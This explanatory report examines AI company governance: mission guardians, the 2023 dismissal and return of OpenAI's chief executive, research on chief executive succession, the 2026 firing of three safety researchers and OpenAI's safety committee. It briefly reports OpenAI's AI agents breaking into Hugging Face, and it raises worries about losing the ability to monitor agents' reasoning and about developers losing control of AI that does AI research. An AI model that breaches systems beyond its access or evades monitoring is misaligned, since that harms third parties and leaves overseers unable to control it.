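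Weiss adds that investors and founders can also apply pressure. Venture capitalists invest in stages and can refuse to fund the next one, and a famous founder can threaten to quit. To show how this pressure affects well-meaning guardians, Weiss imagines a startup that has almost run out of cash. Its investor will let it close unless it releases its first product immediately, without a safety feature that would add 10 units to the product's value to society.

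If the product is worth 5 units without the safety feature, the guardians release it, because society would get nothing from a bankrupt company. Guardians who give in may therefore be making the best choice open to them, although without the threat society would have had a product with the feature, worth 15. If the product would do 5 units of net harm without the feature, the guardians refuse and the company closes, even though a safe version would have been worth 5. Weiss concludes that only people determined to minimize risk at any cost could resist the pressure completely, and that they would also deny society useful products.

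The investor in this story also loses everything if the company closes. An investor who was sure that the guardians would refuse might be better off paying for the feature. A published rule that the guardians cannot waive could therefore give them some bargaining power. The story best fits a young company with one source of money. Anthropic now has public shareholders and large revenues, so no single investor could close it this way, though it still depends on a few suppliers of computing power.

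Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, object to mixing a public mission with private investment, arguing that such hybrids inherit the weaknesses of nonprofits and ordinary companies without the strengths of either. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), they explain that investors cannot discipline such a company in the usual ways, and that the nonprofit lacks a board truly separate from the business. Directors who represent the public have no money or staff to support them, so they lend the company legitimacy without restraining it much.

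All of these critics rely heavily on the same five days at OpenAI. Weiss acknowledges that two companies are too few to generalize from. The crisis was also about the dismissal of a chief executive, which could threaten everyone's job and shares. A committee that asks for another month of testing puts much less at risk, so staff and investors have less reason to revolt. The episode is good evidence that guardians can lose a fight over who runs the company, but much weaker evidence that they would lose one over a delay.

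### When safety is good business

Safety and commercial interests may not conflict in most decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its public benefit and its commercial success seldom conflicted from day to day, and that it needed the trust mainly for extreme events. Weiss lists several ways an unsafe product can hurt its maker, including bad publicity, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Startups have less money than large technology companies to survive any of these. Businesses that use AI can also be sued, which gives them a reason to ask for safer products. Plaintiffs sued the insurer UnitedHealthcare, for example, over a model that they said had cut off elderly patients' coverage too early.

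Weakening the profit motive can make a company less safe. Weiss gives the example of two investors who each own half of a startup worth $100 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An investor whose return is uncapped would gain $2.5 million on average, and so would support the feature. If the other investor's return is capped at $50 million, that investor could lose $5 million but gain nothing, and so has a financial reason to vote against the feature. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits partly to make them care less about money and more about safety.

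The market protects people mainly from problems that customers notice. If a model invents facts, leaks their data or stops working, customers can switch to a competitor. But a company that buys a model because it writes excellent code may never learn that the same model helped someone else attack a hospital's computers. The coding ability the company pays for may even have made the attack possible.

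Lawsuits fill part of this gap. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue even if they were never a customer. Propaganda is harder to fight in court, because it may harm millions of people a little without harming anyone enough to make a case worthwhile. Customers can also prefer fewer limits, as the Defense Department did when it asked Anthropic to remove the last two limits.

Some dangers may arise before an AI system becomes a product. Christiano's main concern is that AI will soon take over AI research, and that developers will then lose control of the much more powerful systems that result. A developer could do this research with models it had never released, so customers could not complain about it, and a committee that could only block product launches could not stop it.

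### What the argument needs in order to hold

The case for a veto depends on companies facing decisions, even if only occasionally, where the company expects to gain, society can expect to lose, and neither customers nor courts can make the company choose differently. The risks of misuse and loss of control could plausibly produce such decisions. Developers with enough insurance to pay for a catastrophe would face fewer of them, and outside regulation might prevent some of the rest.

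An overseer must also be able to recognize these decisions, which takes independent evidence about the danger and a willingness to consider what users lose when a product is late. The veto must then hold despite the reaction of the investors, employees and suppliers the company depends on. Even if it holds, it protects the public only if rivals don't soon release something just as dangerous, and an overseer at one company has no authority over the others.

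## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and no investor could overrule them. They took him back within five days, and three of the four who had voted against him lost their seats. Much of the evidence about why this happened emerged only in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, took the company to trial and the people involved had to testify under oath.

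### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

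Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left, giving him and the three independent directors a majority.

On Thursday 16 November, these four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Brockman, the chairman, did not know about the meeting. OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal on Friday, and the most specific reason it gave was a lack of candor that had hindered the directors' work. Confino reported that Microsoft learned of the decision a minute before the public did.

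The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned that day. Three more people resigned within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend, the directors negotiated with Altman about his return while also looking for a replacement. They discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to Toner's testimony (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much keener on the merger than he was, but Toner publicly denied this, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The merger talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

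Meanwhile, Murati tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and offered jobs to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.

On Monday 20 November, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Field's count, more than 750 employees eventually signed, nearly the entire staff.

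The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, when the board also added three directors with experience of running or advising large organizations.

### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

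Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling the directors.

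*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two other complaints about safety approvals. Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, though he said he did not benefit from it.

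Sutskever made the case against Altman in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had asked him to write. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo to the directors by a form of disappearing email, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer made the memo look weaker. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her account of why Altman left an earlier job running Y Combinator, a startup investor, but she had heard it from another executive. He never asked that executive or the other people named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". The memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them.

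The allegations may still be true, and Murati confirmed some of them. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The most serious allegation concerned the deployment safety board, a group inside OpenAI that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review anyway.

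Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put a stronger version to one of his expert witnesses, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. This seems to be the same episode, and if so, Murati's testimony contradicts Molo. Sutskever's memo covered it too, but he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. The evidence that the model skipped the review is therefore poor. There is fairly good evidence that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice, although it comes mainly from Murati, and Altman may have misunderstood Kwon.

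Altman rejected his former colleagues' descriptions of him. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in his testimony (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

All of these witnesses had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever have founded AI companies of their own, though Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, which gave him a reason to protect its reputation. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. Toner had also been in a dispute with Altman over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she said in an interview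 that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported removing her.

Four senior people gave much the same account under oath, which is strong evidence that Altman's colleagues had stopped believing him. The evidence for individual incidents is weaker, because the directors had heard about several of them from the same person, Murati, directly or through Sutskever.

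### What the outside law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, that the departing directors had demanded an inquiry as a condition of leaving. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

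WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to Fortune (2023), Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

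The directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not to stop a dangerous product. The loss of trust still mattered for safety, because the board relied on Altman for information about safety approvals. McCauley testified that she joined in 2018 cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investors, but that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 she and her colleagues doubted what Altman was telling them.

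WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had rushed. They had not warned important stakeholders, completed an inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board took this as support for keeping him, but it does not mean the old board was wrong about him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to.

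OpenAI never released a full report on the review. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Some directors told the reporters that doubts about the review might make another one necessary. Altman also had some influence over who commissioned it. He testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review.

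The findings about the rushed process are the easiest to accept because Toner and Sutskever later confirmed much of them under oath. To assess the judgment about Altman's conduct in the same way, outsiders would need to see the evidence behind it.

### What the jury decided

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and enriching themselves, and he asked the court to remove both men from their posts. Musk's lawyers raised Altman's honesty, though it was not the basis of the suit, because they wanted the jury to doubt what he said.

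On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about for longer than that when he sued in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged wrongdoing, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

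The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and nobody had asked them whether its directors were right to dismiss Altman. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

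### Why the legal right was not enough

Neither side's lawyers have seriously questioned the board's right to dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. WilmerHale, working for OpenAI, accepted that the directors had this discretion. But for the dismissal to last, other people had to accept the new chief executive, and the directors had done little to ensure this.

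Murati was the most important of these people. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence, and the directors apparently took this to mean she wanted Altman gone. In 2022 she had sent Altman a written list of complaints about constant changes of priority and his habit of going around her. She testified that her criticisms were "completely management related", that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully.

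Toner remembered it differently. She testified that Murati would serve only if the board could make its decision look legitimate, and that Murati failed to see that her own support would have done that. Murati never told her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. By Sunday night Murati was texting Altman that she hoped Nadella could help undo the choice of Shear, whom she called "rando twitch guy". The directors could have asked Murati before the vote whether she would defend their decision in public, and if they did, they badly misjudged her answer.

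The directors also failed to explain the dismissal to everyone else. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told the directors at a meeting that the whole team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resned within 30 minutes. On Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its supervision of the company, but it again gave no details.

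The board would have found it difficult to explain the firing fully, because doing so might have exposed Murati and Sutskever as its sources. Farrow and Marantz also found no single damning incident in Sutskever's material, only a series of alleged deceptions that might each have seemed minor. Meanwhile, Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been an "evil coup".

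Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". He seriously misjudged them, since they had financial as well as personal reasons to object. An employee share sale was pending, and many of them would have lost a great deal of money if it had collapsed. The sale went through in February 2024.

Not everyone who signed the letter did so for money. Sutskever, for example, said he was not worried about his own shares. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he described his reversal as "a Hail Mary". The letter shows that nearly everyone wanted OpenAI to survive, but it does not show how many of them thought Altman had been honest with the board.

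Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology, so employees who quit could have carried on with much the same work there. Nadella feared that Altman's team might join a rival such as Google or start their own company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026), and he testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band". The offer put enough pressure on the board that Microsoft did not have to cut off OpenAI's computing power.

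The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman, because even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three had a majority of the four remaining votes. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but did not think this was such a case.

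Her position had some logic, because a nonprofit with a duty to humanity does not have to preserve its business in all circumstances. But the directors would have kept authority over a company with hardly any employees, because most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued building the same kind of models there, outside the nonprofit's control.

### Was the board overpowered, or did it use its power badly?

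Many commentators concluded that financial interests had overpowered the nonprofit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the board an "intended nonprofit firewall" that could not withstand "raw money power". Days after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as under Microsoft's de facto control.

Later events give this reading some support. Altman had a say in who would oversee him, and he later joined the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment Team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left the company in May 2024. At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether he could fire himself, since he ran both the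 nonprofit and the business it controls. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

The directors still got an outside inquiry, and one of the four who had voted for the dismissal remained on the board. In March 2024 the new board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. "De facto control" overstates Microsoft's position, since Nadella could not prevent the dismissal and did not learn of it in time to object.

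The other explanation is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer. WilmerHale's inquiry, which might have given the staff a reason to accept the decision, came after the board had reversed it.

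The directors' best defense against this criticism is that they needed secrecy. If they had consulted Microsoft or questioned a dozen executives, Altman would probably have found out and, as Sutskever feared, could have organized his supporters before the vote instead of after it.

However, the need for secrecy ended with the vote. The directors could have suspended Altman on full pay, announced an outside investigation the same day and promised to publish its results. They could have called Nadella an hour before the announcement instead of a minute and, if they had any way of ensuring it, told the staff that the share sale would go ahead. The employees might have revolted anyway. But suspending Altman would have threatened their jobs and shares much less than firing him, and Murati might have found an investigation easier to defend.

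The evidence that the board used its power badly is more direct, because two directors and the law firm agree about the main mistakes. It is harder to say whether a careful board would have won. Such a board would have needed Murati or another respected executive to run the company, most of the researchers to stay, and Microsoft to keep supplying computers without hiring the researchers away. With better preparation, the directors might have secured all of this. But they could not legally compel any of it, so even a well-run dismissal would have depended on the consent of people with a large financial interest in keeping Altman.

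## Would a different chief executive settle the conflict?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 hoped that a successor would be more honest with them, but he returned within five days, before they could find out. In April 2026 shareholders revived the discussion of a successor, thinking mainly about OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

### Why the person at the top matters

Directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. OpenAI's former directors testified that they could not rely on what Altman told them. The chief executive or a deputy often decides when a product is ready, so the board may not consider a release unless a rule requires it.

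A chief executive's outside investments can make it unclear whose interests a decision serves. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI and earned a salary of $66,000 there in 2024. But he has built up holdings in hundreds of startups, some of which later signed lucrative deals with OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in April 2026.

One of Altman's largest holdings is in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. When Helion began to run short of cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's value in January 2025. Some employees doubted that the technology would work. Others stayed out of an internal chat about the deal because they worried that their messages might end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest, but it agreed to a contract that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's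 electricity by 2035. Helion has since cited that contract in talks with investors.

OpenAI had some safeguards. Altman stood aside from its decisions about Helion, and the company turned down the investment he wanted. The board formed after the 2023 crisis had set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, and in July 2026 it chose Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY Mellon, to chair the committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. But OpenAI has never published the details of its conflict policy, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy allows a chief executive to propose such a deal.

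Listed companies usually bar their top executives from large outside stakes and pay them partly in shares. If OpenAI did the same, its chief executive's interests would be clearer, but he or she would also gain more from releasing a model early.

The shareholders who doubted Altman suggested Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, as a possible replacement. OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman, and Taylor called him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. Altman had said on a podcast that he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company. He remains chief executive, but Greg Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*) and was running day-to-day operations by August, according to *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026).

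The shareholders wanted someone who could take a company valued at about $850 billion public. That person might well be more open about conflicts of interest, because investors in public companies expect it, but there is no reason to think they would hold back more models.

### What a successor would inherit

A new chief executive would face the same investors and rivals, and manage a staff still paid partly in shares. The three extra months of testing in the earlier example would cost the company as much under any chief executive. A cautious one might accept the loss, but would have to persuade the board to do so again for the next model, and a later chief executive might not try.

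People who left OpenAI to start their own companies could correct what they thought had gone wrong there. Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter before he and Anthropic's six other founders left. They could have relied solely on a chief executive they trusted, but they also made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and later added the trust. According to TIME, this went against venture capitalists' usual advice to innovate on the product and leave the company's structure alone.

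Sutskever and Murati, who had complained about Altman personally, instead started companies without mission guardians. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Safe Superintelligence said in 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. That protection lasts only as long as its leaders and investors want it to. Sutskever and Murati's decision doesn't prove that they think guardians are useless, since founders often want control and these two had seen a board nearly destroy a company.

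Anthropic offers a better test, because it has a different chief executive and competes in the same market. Some of its safety staff have left with complaints similar to those of staff who left OpenAI. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. At about the same time, Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned and suggested that the company struggled to let its values guide its actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the problem is "not about one particular company".

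Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff took the danger more seriously than many at OpenAI did but still joined the race. But he was mainly warning about the future, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor.

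### How much a new chief executive usually changes

Economists have tried to measure how much individual managers affect investment, debt, profits and share prices. This research doesn't cover product safety, so its results apply only loosely to this question.

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. If managers influence policy, debt should be higher than usual at each company where a manager who likes to borrow has worked. Statistical models explained, on average, just over four percentage points more of the variation in companies' policies when they accounted for who the managers were. Managers had particularly large effects on acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting.

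But boards don't choose managers at random. A board that has already decided to buy its competitors may hire someone known for acquisitions, and the new manager then appears to have caused the change. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) therefore studied departures that the board had not chosen. An early version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies. After a chief executive died, fell ill or retired in the normal way, the three economists found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability.

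Companies did make unusual policy changes after departures that were not accidental in this way, especially when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that a new chief executive brings new policies mainly when the board wants them. An AI company's board could hire a chief executive for their caution, but only if it already wanted the company to be more cautious.

Averages can also hide large effects in both directions. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies. After the 152 sudden deaths, share prices fell by only about 1% on average over four days, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors' first reaction predicted whether profits would later improve or decline. This suggests that some chief executives clearly matter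 a great deal, even if the typical one does not.

Only one of these studies deals directly with risk, and that risk is financial. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) tracked 1,683 managers who moved between companies and measured each company's beta, which is how strongly its shares move with the stock market. When the market rises or falls by 10%, shares with a beta of 1 tend to do the same. Hiring a manager from the cautious end of the range (the 25th percentile) lowered beta by 0.201, so those shares would move by about 8%. Hiring one from the bolder end (the 75th percentile) raised it by 0.161, so they would move by nearly 12%. Managers evidently differ in how much financial risk they take, but a company with a low beta can still sell a dangerous product.

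### Companies that depend on a founder

Altman, Brockman and Amodei all helped found the companies they run, and founders can be unusually hard to replace. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found that sales at the larger startups fell by about 60% on average. The disruption of losing a leader doesn't explain all of this, because the damage was much smaller when the dead chief executive was an outside hire, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*

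Losing other early staff also hurts a startup. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that when an employee from a startup's first year died, the company's revenue and employment suffered for at least ten years. A board that removes a founder therefore has to consider which early employees might leave too.

Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, examined 11,929 companies backed by venture capital, about 15% of which had replaced a founder. Those that had done so performed worse than the others, but struggling companies are also more likely to replace their founders. To isolate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' rules on non-compete agreements, which can stop an experienced executive from joining a new employer. Where the rules made it easier to hire a replacement, investors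 replaced more founders, and this made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether.

The two sets of results are compatible because investors can wait until they have found someone good, while a death comes without warning. OpenAI's board chose when to act in 2023 but had no lasting replacement ready, so the company suffered much of the disruption of a sudden death. OpenAI is also far larger now than the Norwegian startups. In the study by Jenter and colleagues, share prices fell by 6.7% after sudden deaths at the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6% at the largest third. These results don't show whether replacing a founder makes products safer, since Ewens and Marx counted a profitable exit for investors as success.

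A succession plan would at least help customers foresee a change of chief executive. *Changing of the Guards* covers more than 3,000 listed companies and finds that those with formal plans were 8% less likely to force out their chief executive. *CEO succession roulette* (2022) adds that companies with plans appointed fewer interim chiefs and lost fewer other executives. Better-run companies may be more likely to have a plan, which could explain part of the difference.

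### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety oversight also depends on employees well below the chief executive, because they run the tests and notice when something is wrong. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

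Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and was investigating the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned that the people closest to the risks would now be afraid to speak, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

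OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement, in which OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private.

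Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi acknowledges that the company may have good legal reasons not to publish the findings. Korbak, one of the researchers, worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November it announced an agreement for METR to work inside the company.

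Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong. In their letter to the board and its safety committee, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A chief executive could do this quickly, but the case doesn't show that a different chief executive would have kept the three. OpenAI's research leaders defended the decision, and its head of safety delivered the news to Korbak.

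### Should safety-minded staff leave?

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model launches, also resigned that autumn. He objected to the company's practice of releasing models, then finding and fixing their problems, because failures could become more serious as models improved. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he wanted a cultural change more than another safety rule. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

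Robinson's complaint is probably the best argument for a new chief executive, who can decide whom to promote and whether to delay a launch. But Robinson also wrote that the other companies building this technology were not careful enough.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admitted in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he had once played down the dangers so he could keep doing work he loved. Money can also lead people to play down the dangers. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

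The case for staying is that insiders can do things outsiders can't. Korbak could help METR understand what had happened at Hugging Face because he worked at OpenAI. If people like him leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less, and fewer employees will be willing to tell evaluators where to look. Some who stay are also outspoken. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe.

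A mass departure might force a company to change course. The threat of one did at OpenAI in 2023, but nearly all of the staff joined it. Wang estimated that the roughly 1,400 people who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development were 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a petition, so the share who would leave is probably far smaller.

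Staying therefore seems most worthwhile for people who can get evidence to someone with the power to act on it. The October dismissals weaken the case for staying even for them, because staff can no longer be sure what they may share. Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic for METR, where he can use what he learned inside without depending on an AI company for his job.

### What a new chief executive could change

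A more candid chief executive could remove much of the conflict that comes from poor information. They could give directors the test results before a release, including the bad ones, and let safety staff speak to directors without a manager present. Publishing the conflict policy and writing clear rules for contact with evaluators would also help. The board could demand all of this from Altman too, so replacing him would be necessary only if he refused or the directors could not believe what he told them.

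The commercial cost of caution is much harder for one person to change. A new chief executive could accept a delay that Altman would not, but could not stop a rival from releasing a similar model in the meantime, or make investors and staff indifferent to the value of their shares. The directors would also have to keep supporting a chief executive whose caution was losing the company money.

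## What can OpenAI's safety committee stop, and has it used that power?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can now overrule the company's chief executive on safety without dismissing anyone. Its powers rest on the terms that two states obtained before they let OpenAI reorganize its business in October 2025.

### What the states obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to run its business as a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both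 offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware's are nearly the same.

The OpenAI Foundation holds special Class N shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

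Other shareholders can remove directors too. The company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the reorganization. They can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it.

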